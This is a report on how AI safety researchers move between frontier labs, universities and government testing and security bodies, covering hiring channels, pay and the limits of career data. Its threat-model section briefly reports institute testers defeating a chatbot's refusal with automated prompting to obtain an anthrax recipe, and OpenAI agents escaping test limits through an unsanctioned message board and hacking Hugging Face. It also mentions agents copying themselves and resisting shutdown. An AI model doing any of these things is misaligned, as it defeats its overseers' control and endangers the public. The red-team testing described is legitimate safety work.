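# Movement of AI Safety Researchers between Labs, Academia and National Security Institutions

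## The people, the institutions and the kinds of move

AI safety research is technical and policy research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. For years, safety researchers worked mainly in universities, small nonprofits and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). In 2023 governments began to build their own testing bodies and hired researchers from the labs and universities to staff them. Some of those researchers have since left. Meanwhile, intelligence officers, soldiers and civil servants have taken jobs at the labs and at safety nonprofits.

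Few people make these moves, but the moves connect organisations with very different habits. Labs sell products, universities publish research, and intelligence agencies keep secrets. It is hard to establish whether people bring ideas and habits with them or go where others already share their views.

### One career

Jade Leung has worked in academia, at an AI lab and in government. She took a doctorate in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's profile *Jade Leung*. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). BusinessCloud reports that she became governance lead there in June 2022 and joined the British government in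 October 2023. She became chief technology officer of what is now the AI Security Institute, the UK body that tests advanced models (the "UK institute" from here on).

In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) states that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. She gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her three new roles: vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The civil servant Ollie Ilott leads the Taskforce, a unit in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI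 Taskforce* (2026).

Her career shows that one person can go from a university nonprofit to a lab and then to the centre of government in under a decade. It also includes changes that are hard to classify as moves. In 2025 she added a post without leaving the institute, and in her latest change she went partly back to a university while continuing some work in government. Anyone counting moves has to decide how to treat changes like these.

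Her case can't show how many others have followed the same route, and reporters wrote about her because she is senior and visible. Her job history also can't show whether the institute does anything differently because she was there. She is not quite a typical "AI safety researcher", although she spent three years as chief technology officer of a technical institute.

### Researchers, policy staff and security professionals

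Press reports about AI safety staff tend to merge people who do quite different work.

Technical safety researchers code and run experiments on AI models. They try to break a model's safeguards and measure whether it behaves as its developers intended. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who came to the UK's AI Security Institute after Harvard, leads its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, is also a technical safety researcher. He and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the institute's *About* page.

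AI policy staff draft rules, negotiate with companies and advise ministers. Some also research how to govern AI, which is how Leung started. Matt Clifford, her predecessor as the Prime Minister's adviser, is also in this group. In 2026 he accepted a job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the job as global lobbying and saw a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint about public office is serious, but it isn't relevant to where safety researchers go, because Clifford was never one of them.

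Security professionals come from intelligence, the armed forces or the parts of government that deal with weapons and cyberattacks. Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, before becoming the UK institute's interim director.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Star, counted roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies. Listing the three together could suggest that they supplied similar numbers of staff. The institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in industry, academic and nonprofit labs, and mentions the national security community only in describing its policy, operations and strategy teams. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), also spoke of over a hundred technical experts in *Building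 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. If that is right, the former intelligence staff work mostly on the non-technical side, though Beaumont's appointment shows that they can also be put in charge.

This report is mainly about the movement of technical safety researchers. Policy staff and security professionals also matter because they affect what the researchers do after they move. Policy staff help decide which questions get funded and who sees the answers. Security professionals know how real attackers behave and are used to telling colleagues only what they need to know. If a testing body hired a dozen machine-learning researchers and a director from GCHQ in the same year, then shifted its work towards cyberattacks, anyone who tracked only the researchers would probably wrongly attribute the shift to them.

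### Where they work

Four kinds of institution employ these people, along with a fifth sort of organisation that sits between them.

| Institution | Examples | What a researcher finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Unreleased models, large computing budgets, very high pay |
| Universities and nonprofits | University of Oxford, GovAI | Wide choice of problems, freedom to publish |
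| Government testing bodies | The UK institute, the US centre | Early access to several companies' models, a line to ministers or agencies |
| National security institutions | GCHQ, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the National Security Council | Secret intelligence about attackers, operational work |
| Bridging organisations | RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Colleagues from both government and AI research |

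The testing bodies depend on the labs more than their official status suggests. The UK institute is best known for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand a model over and relies on the labs' goodwill. Its researchers also don't receive information on how the companies train their top models, according to The Star. A recruit from a lab therefore brings a general understanding of how such models are made, which the institute can't demand from anyone and which may be as useful to it as any particular theory of AI risk.

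Bridging organisations are think tanks and research nonprofits that exchange staff with both government and the AI field. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, says its purpose is to bring technologists, policymakers and industry leaders together on security problems. One of its projects is on AI in nuclear command and control. A researcher can spend two years at such an organisation, working beside former officials, without entering government.

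### Civilian bodies with security work

The UK's AI Security Institute is a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. It took the word "Security" into its name in February 2025 but did not become an intelligence agency. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, and not every post needs security vetting, according to its *Careers* page. Nationality rules are tighter for non-technical staff. GCHQ, by contrast, required British citizenship and Developed Vetting in a 2024 advert. Developed Vetting is the highest level of British clearance and usually requires ten or more years of recent residence in the UK. Everyone in the country's intelligence community undertakes it, according to the advert.

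The UK's AI Security Institute still works with national security agencies, and some of its posts are close to secret work. Its *Research Scientist* advert for chemical and biological risks required Developed Vetting and restricted who could apply. Posts at research institutes outside government can be just as close to such work. According to a 2026 advert, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has an Offensive Security Unit that is part of a government laboratory initiative on AI security. Another of its adverts required eligibility for the same clearance. A researcher's post is therefore a better guide than their employer to how much secret material they see.

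The United States has a broadly similar testing body in the Commerce Department, called the "US centre" from here on. It has had three names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security and coordinating with the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and others. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a joint testing group that the centre has chaired since November 2024. The group's first participants included the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A scientist at the centre may therefore work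 with the NSA every week while remaining a Commerce Department employee.

These arrangements can also change without anyone changing employer. In autumn 2026, officials at the US centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The request moved the centre closer to the president, a change that an account based only on job moves would miss.

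### Threat models, misuse and loss of control

Much of the argument about these moves concerns threat models, which are explicit accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and how severe the harm would be. Testers need a threat model before they can choose a test, because no one can examine an AI model for danger in general.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for attacks or crime. The Star reported that in the spring of 2026 four of the UK institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. In the threat model behind the exercise, someone who wants to kill but lacks the knowledge gets instructions from a chatbot, buys the materials, makes the weapon and releases it.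 The experts tested only the step of getting instructions. How much further a chatbot would get a novice than a search engine or a textbook would is a separate question. Researchers call this difference "uplift", and NIST has published draft guidance on measuring it.

Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions and that people cannot readily stop. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They also hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, though no criminal had directed them to do so. Onwurah asked the government by letter what it made of the episode. In more serious versions of this threat, agents also copy themselves to other computers and resist attempts to shut them down. The UK institute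 studies both abilities, under the headings of control and autonomy.

The categories overlap most in cybersecurity. The UK institute has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A model that can complete the attack would be useful to a criminal gang, and would also have a skill that an AI agent needs to escape. The same experiment can be reported as work on misuse one year and on loss of control the next, so a change of label is weak evidence that anyone's research has changed.

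The official lists of risks also differ. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and disruption to society. The US centre's remit emphasises "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, all of which fit best under misuse. A researcher who cares mainly about runaway AI systems might well prefer London to Washington for that reason alone, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

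### Influence, selection or common cause

When an institution changes after someone joins it, the newcomer may have brought the idea (influence). Alternatively, the institution may have picked the newcomer because they already agreed with where it was heading (selection), or an outside event may have both changed the institution's course and brought the newcomer in (common cause).

Leung's arrival fits all of these. GovAI lists her among the writers of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the institute she joined is known for such tests. This looks like influence. The Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and helping to build its programme of work, but governments tend to praise departing advisers, and the statement names no decision that would have gone differently without her. However,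 the paper came out in May 2023, months before she took the job, so the people who hired her could already have known her views. There was also outside pressure. Earlier in 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street. Sunak later recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The New York Times traces the institute's origin to that meeting. If so, the same alarm led to both the institute and Leung's job there.

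The first thing to check is the dates, because a newcomer can only have influenced a change that came after they arrived. If the idea was already in the institution's plans or job adverts, selection (hiring someone who fits an existing plan) becomes more likely. The order of events proves little by itself, because an outside event can fall in the same month as a hire. If similar institutions made the same change at about the same time without such a hire, the newcomer probably wasn't the cause.

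Specific methods are better evidence of a researcher's influence on a new employer than the employer's general direction. Much of the field came to worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a new cyber team is very weak evidence of who inspired it. When an unusual test design or technical definition appears in one researcher's earlier papers and then in the new employer's methods, it is much harder to explain without that person.

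The UK institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November. The Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, presented the letter with the warning that a new breakthrough had sped up AI and that the people behind it risk losing control. Researchers from the labs may well have shaped the warning, but its timing is not enough to show that they did. The institute already listed control and autonomy among its research areas when Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, ran it, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed politicians only four months before the letter.

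Selection and influence can also both be true. An institution may hire someone for their general view and then adopt their specific methods, in which case selection explains the direction of the work and influence explains how it is done. Separating the two would require internal evidence, such as the shortlist for the post, drafts from before and after the person arrived, and the recollections of colleagues who argued for something else. If every candidate on the shortlist held the same view, the choice of this one can't explain why the institution adopted it. Departures, such as those of Leung and Irving, who both left their full-time posts at the UK institute in 2026, offer a rougher test. If a line of work declines after its sponsor leaves, it probably owed a good deal to them. Work that continues is harder to interpret, because a very influential newcomer leaves behind colleagues who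 think the same way.

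## What public career data show

No public register records who has moved between AI labs, universities and government testing bodies. Anyone counting the moves has to piece them together from headcounts, job profiles, alumni surveys and the affiliations on research papers. Most of these sources exist for other purposes. They leave out different groups of people, and all miss staff whose jobs are secret.

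### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese got these numbers by searching for safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each one worked on safety. Anthropic has 40 technical FTEs on the list, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The UK institute has 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. The US centre has ten, all listed as non-technical, even though testing models is a large part of its job.

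People who work at the listed organisations soon found errors. One commenter said the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, had 18 technical staff, but the list has ten. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The first commenter also pointed out that the method only counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics who do the same research under another name. McAleese agreed. The total of 1,100 is probably right to within a factor of about two, and is more likely to be too low than too high.

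By these figures, the two testing bodies employed about 8% of the field in 2025, but headcounts don't show where anyone worked before.

### Building a table of moves

A table of moves has one row per job change. Each row lists the person, the old and new employers, the date, the kind of work and the evidence, such as an official announcement, a staff page or a LinkedIn profile. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a move.

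*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks job moves using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. It counts a move when a person's consecutive jobs were at employers with different ultimate owners, and dates the move by the year the new job began.

Applying these rules unchanged would miss many of the moves that matter here. The study covers only companies and ends in 2022, before either testing body existed. It also treats a subsidiary as part of its owner, which is reasonable for Google DeepMind and Alphabet. But treating the British government as a single owner would leave out Adam Beaumont's move from GCHQ to the UK institute. Li and colleagues identify AI moves by looking for AI terms in the description of the old job, so an intelligence officer whose description had none could join Anthropic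 without appearing in the AI network.

Moves are harder to count when people hold part-time or overlapping posts. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026), a study of professors, counts a move only if the person has none of the same employers from one year to the next. A looser rule would count every new employer. The two rules give very different results for the job changes of Jade Leung and Matt Clifford.

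| Change of post | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leung leaves OpenAI for the UK institute (2023) | Move | Move |
| Leung also becomes the Prime Minister's AI adviser (2025) | No move | Move |
| Leung gives up both full-time posts, becomes the institute's vice-chair and takes a part-time fellowship at Stanford (2026) | No move | Move |
| Clifford accepts a job at Anthropic and remains chair of ARIA (2026) | No move | Move |

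One move counts under the strict rule and four count under the loose rule. It is better to record all four and mark each as complete, added or partial, so that readers can apply either rule.

### Net flow

Once the table exists, one can compute an institution's net flow by subtracting departures from arrivals over the same period. The same calculation works for a pair of institutions, such as the UK institute and the labs.

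Net flow is very sensitive to missing rows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people join a testing body from the labs in one year and 15 leave it for the labs. The true net flow is 20 − 15 = +5. If the table records only 8 of the arrivals and 12 of the departures, it gives 8 − 12 = −4, and the body appears to be losing people to the labs when it is gaining them. The sign would be right if the table missed the same share of moves in both directions, but there is no reason to expect that. A lab may well announce that it has hired a government tester, while a government team may never name its junior staff.

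Public career data can have serious gaps. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk that is no longer maintained, has a table of 105 moves by 80 people, with one move into the US centre and none into the UK institute. Yet Leung's move to the UK institute from OpenAI and Beaumont's from GCHQ are both well documented. Because the table omits these moves, it can't be used to calculate the institute's net flow.

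Headcounts partly avoid the problem, because the change in an institution's headcount equals its arrivals minus its departures, whoever those people were. The UK institute had no staff before 2023 and, on McAleese's estimate, about 75 FTEs in September 2025, so its net inflow was about 75. But 75 arrivals and no departures would give the same figure as 150 arrivals and 75 departures, and the headcount doesn't show how many of the arrivals came from labs.

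Subtracting one headcount from another also works only when both use the same definition. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, while McAleese counted 50. Some of the difference is probably growth, and some may come from McAleese's method of estimating from websites. The UK taskforce that preceded the institute reported its researchers' combined years of experience, which makes comparison even harder because one veteran can add as many years as several new graduates.

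### Former officials in the AI industry

The best list of moves from government to AI companies comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes them. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials in the AI industry by 3 August 2026. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reported a total above 100 nine days later. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the defence contractor Palantir 3.

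The project's staff searched for former officials at AI companies and checked their job histories against professional biographies and government records. They published their rules for inclusion, so the individual moves are fairly easy to verify. The group's hostility to the industry gives little reason to doubt that these people changed jobs, but it could have affected whom the project included. The project's definition of the AI industry includes chipmakers, lobby groups, consultancies and venture capital firms, and the four companies above account for less than half of the total.

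Most of the officials the project describes worked on policy, security or procurement. Katrina Mulligan, for example, held a senior post in the Defense Department and now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The tracker is therefore good evidence that officials have moved to the labs, but very weak evidence about safety researchers.

The project can't give a rate either. It looked for officials who had joined AI companies, and doesn't report how many senior officials served under Biden or how many went to banks, law firms or universities. It also didn't look for people who moved from AI companies into government. The period was unusual too, because political appointees normally leave when the presidency changes party, and the project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay. A hundred moves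 in the 19 months after such a change don't show what happens in an ordinary year. The project also argues that companies hire these people to gain political influence, but that claim needs different evidence.

### Surveys of fellowship alumni

Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which pay them to do supervised research or policy work for a few months. The organisers want to know what their fellows do afterwards, so they have produced more career data than most employers.

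MATS, one of the largest research fellowships, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the intended goals) or control (trying to contain those that don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% in total were still in the field (MATS, 2024).

However, only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni answered. The true share would be about 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90% if they had all stayed. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule out anything in between. It also grouped people on the labs' safety teams with people at nonprofits, and it has no separate figure for government.

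A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, and MATS (2026) broke down 106 of them by cohort. The published table implies that about 101 of the 106 worked at AI safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs. The two groups could overlap if a lab's safety team counts as a safety organisation. The accompanying text gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%, so either the text and table use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The survey data included government as a type of employer, but the published table omits it. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

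LinkedIn profiles can cover people who don't answer surveys, but they miss people who don't post. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS and GovAI. About 80% of the alumni seemed to still be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay had no formal definition of "working in AI safety" and called the result a rough indication. Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. People who left for unrelated jobs or joined intelligence agencies might well drop the fellowship from their profiles, which would distort the result.

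The surveys are even weaker evidence that fellowships cause people to move. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without pay, and Thomas-Walters suggests that people this determined might have entered the field anyway. She proposes comparing applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. The programmes already hold the scores, and much of the career information is public. MATS's Ryan Kidd replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner. The same comparison could test whether it does this by measuring how long each group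 took to find a first job in the field.

The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to Horizon's job advert for a *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows had taken up placements since 2022, and Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026. Horizon also says that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government, in an announcement that Binghamton University reprinted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

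"Policy and government" is a broad category that can include both a think tank researcher and a State Department official, and Horizon gives neither a breakdown nor the number of alumni behind the percentage. The total also includes biotechnology specialists. The figures do show that dozens of people have used this route into Washington. Fellows are hard to classify in a table of moves because Horizon pays them while the host organisation directs their work. A table that recorded only who pays them would list a fellow working in a federal agency as a nonprofit employee.

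### Affiliations on research papers

Researchers list their employer on their papers, so a long publication record gives a rough job history. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to follow people from universities into companies. They assigned each researcher to the institution listed on most of their papers each year, so a summer internship wouldn't count as a new job. They excluded anyone they couldn't follow for at least five years.

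Of the remaining 60,701 researchers, 4,751 (8%) had started in academia and later moved to industry. Others moved from companies to universities, but more went to industry, and the gap grew over time. Losses were greatest at the most prestigious universities. When researchers at the top five institutions changed jobs, a quarter of the moves were to companies.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) extends the earlier work and also found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to the private sector. It used 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers and covered the period up to 2021, according to the literature review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). This is the best-supported flow of all because two studies found it using different databases and large samples. However, both studies cover AI researchers in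 general, and both end before governments began hiring for their testing bodies.

The method would need changes before it could track moves into government bodies. In their main analysis, Jurowetzki and colleagues divided employers into industry and everything else, so a move from Oxford to a government laboratory wasn't counted. They also didn't separate people who returned to academia from those who stayed in industry. A more detailed list of employers would fix both problems. But publication records can't be used to track researchers who stop publishing, as one would expect of people who start classified work.

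Newer datasets are larger but do not solve this problem. *Talent In, Talent Out*, from the European think tank interface, covers more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide but excludes China's domestic workforce for lack of data.

### Estimating the people no list contains

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works with lists of names. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch roughly equals the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

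All the numbers in this example are invented. One list, drawn from LinkedIn, names 40 people who have moved from labs or universities to testing bodies. A second, drawn from official announcements, names 30. Twelve people are on both. The first list therefore contains 12 of the 30 people on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all movers, there must be 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 of them. In general:

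estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The lists together name 58 different people (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate implies that 42 more are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, which is almost certainly false for career data. A former team leader from OpenAI has a detailed LinkedIn profile, newspaper coverage and an official announcement when she joins a government body, while a junior engineer may have none of these.

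Suppose there are actually 220 movers, 40 well known and 180 obscure. The LinkedIn list has 40 people, 22 well known and 18 obscure. The official list has 30, 20 well known and 10 obscure. Even if the lists are independent within each group, 11 well-known people (22 × 20 ÷ 40) and one obscure person (18 × 10 ÷ 180) should appear on both. The overlap is again 12 and the estimate is again 100, less than half the true number. The estimate is too low because well-known people are more likely to be on both lists, which increases the overlap, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

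Real lists in this field would probably have this fault. MATS interviewed 23 employers, funders and research leads in late 2025 and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. People hired through a small professional network are also the people that list compilers from that network know about.

One remedy is to estimate senior and junior staff separately and add the results. In the example this gives the correct total of 220 (40 + 180), though an overlap of one person is far too small to trust in practice. Errors can also make the estimate too high. If a compiler misses two matches because the names are spelled differently, the overlap falls to ten and the estimate rises to 120.

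No remedy of this kind can account for staff whose jobs are secret. If the example included another 50 people whose employer forbids them to name it, they would appear on neither list and the overlap wouldn't change, so the estimate would stay at 100. The same would be true of 500 such people. Capture-recapture can estimate how many people the compilers missed, but only among those they had some chance of finding.

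### Directions and rates

One well-documented career proves that a route exists, but even a hundred verified names give only a minimum for how many people have taken it. Public data establish movement from universities to AI companies, from labs and universities to the UK institute, from the US government to the labs, and from specialist careers into Washington policy jobs through fellowships. At least one senior person also moved from GCHQ to the UK institute. The data show the direction of net flow only between universities and AI companies, and only up to about 2021.

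Calculating a rate of movement requires reliable counts of both the people who moved and the people who could have moved. For safety researchers the second group is small, so even small errors in the first count can distort the rate. McAleese's list has 85 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, so overlooking one move from these teams to government would lower the annual rate by more than a percentage point. If the true number of moves were two or three a year, missing one would understate the rate by a half or a third.

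Nobody can currently tell from public sources what share of the labs' safety researchers enter government each year, how long they stay or how many go back. The net flow between the labs and either testing body is also unknown, as is the number of intelligence staff who have joined the labs without making it public. The evidence does not support claims that safety researchers are "flooding into" government or that the labs are "draining" the testing bodies.

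The testing bodies could settle much of this themselves by publishing a yearly count of arrivals and departures, sorted into labs, universities, nonprofits and the rest of government. Each body knows where its recruits last worked and often where its departing staff are going. The counts would show net flows without naming anyone.

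## The rules and channels that make a move possible

Nobody publishes how many researchers move into government, but the rules for these moves are mostly public. A government body can hire a researcher outright, borrow one from another employer, share one with a university, host a fellow whose salary a nonprofit pays, or appoint one as an adviser.

| Channel | Who selects | Who pays | Who supervises | How long | What follows |
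|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire (UK institute) | The institute | The government | The institute | Set by contract | Limits on new jobs for one or two years |
| Secondment under US law | The agency, with the home employer's consent | Either side, by negotiation | The agency | Up to two years, plus two more | Return to the old job |
| Joint university post | Both employers | Both, by agreement | Each for its own share of the work | Set by agreement | Depends on the government contract |
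| Externally funded fellowship | The programme, then the host | The programme | The host | Set by the programme | Depends on the legal basis of the placement |
| Adviser to a minister | The minister | Sometimes nobody | The minister | Set by the minister | Depends on the appointment |

### Direct hiring and pay

The UK AI Security Institute recruits technical staff through public adverts. It says candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. Applicants for non-technical posts don't have to use the set answer formats common in civil service interviews, which helps people from labs and universities who never learned them.

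Pay is a bigger obstacle. The institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary of its technical staff, who receive it in their normal pay and can spend it as they like. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an advert from August 2026, gave these bands:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
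| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At the top level, the allowance is almost half of total pay, but it doesn't count towards the pension. The government contributes 28.97% of base salary, which is about £21,600 a year at level 7 and exactly the same at level 6. If it contributed that percentage of the whole £145,000, it would pay about £42,000.

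The labs generally pay much more, and partly in shares, so the difference is larger than published salary ranges show. Suppose a lab pays an experienced researcher a salary of £300,000 (an invented figure). Moving to the institute at level 7 would mean a cut of £155,000, or 52%, before counting any shares. Without the allowance the cut would be about £225,000, so the allowance closes less than a third of the gap.

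For a junior academic, the same salary bands may well mean a pay rise. The institute should therefore find it easier to recruit from universities than from labs, and those who do come from labs are likely to be unusually keen on the work or already well off. The institute's adverts stress advantages other than pay that are hard to find elsewhere, such as access to unreleased models from several companies and freedom from product deadlines.

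### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

US federal agencies can avoid some of the pay problem by borrowing people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets them take staff temporarily from universities, state, local or tribal governments, and certain other organisations. These other organisations include federally funded research centres and nonprofits that advise governments or do research for them, according to the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*.

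Ordinary companies aren't on the list, so OpenAI couldn't lend a researcher to the US centre under this act. The researcher would have to resign and apply for a government job, or move to a university or eligible nonprofit, which could then lend them after at least 90 days in a career post there.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, explains the procedure in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Managers are supposed to start the process because both organisations would benefit, not because an employee wants a change. The federal agency, the home employer and the employee then sign a written agreement on duties, supervision, pay and conflicts of interest, which doesn't need OPM's approval. The posting can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more, and can be part-time. Either organisation can end it at any time, and it ends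 automatically if the person leaves the home employer.

Most of the flexibility is in the payment terms. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more. People on "detail" remain employees of their home institution. If their duties are designed for the posting, they keep their ordinary salary, so a well-paid professor can work in government without a pay cut.

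Visitors can lead projects and assign work, but they can't rate federal employees' annual performance or discipline them. A visitor's agreement should guarantee their old job or a comparable one when they return. OPM tells agencies not to offer visitors permanent posts, since the act isn't meant to help people change careers. A researcher who wants to stay in government has to be hired by another route.

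### Matheny, Buchanan and the donors

Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's CSET, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While at the White House, he used the act to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

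The newspaper was mainly concerned about CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and supplied almost all of its funding. The foundation's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

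Senator Ted Cruz had already objected to arrangements of this kind. In July 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he asked four federal bodies for details of their borrowed AI staff. In his letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited concerns that such fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as funders of officials' salaries. He also argued that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside to hold back competitors.

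Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his Georgetown professorship, had been careful to follow the law and the ethics rules, and had reported to nobody except Biden and senior aides in the White House. He said that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

Taxpayers bore the cost of Buchanan's government work through the monthly reimbursements, which is a good answer to the claim that a donor paid for it. The reimbursements don't fully answer the worry about influence, because someone who expects to return to a think tank has a reason not to upset its main funder, whoever pays in the meantime. But this is only a motive, and the documents the newspaper described don't show that Moskovitz or CSET told Buchanan what to recommend. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges,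 donors often support people who already agree with them.

Cruz's broader claim about AI companies was weaker. His evidence that outside money paid officials came from press reports and concerned wealthy individuals rather than companies. In the letter, he also named Paul Christiano, then at the US centre, and Tantum Collins, then at the National Security Council, as officials with close ties to leading AI companies. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and Collins at Google DeepMind, but Cruz did not say that either had entered government through the act.

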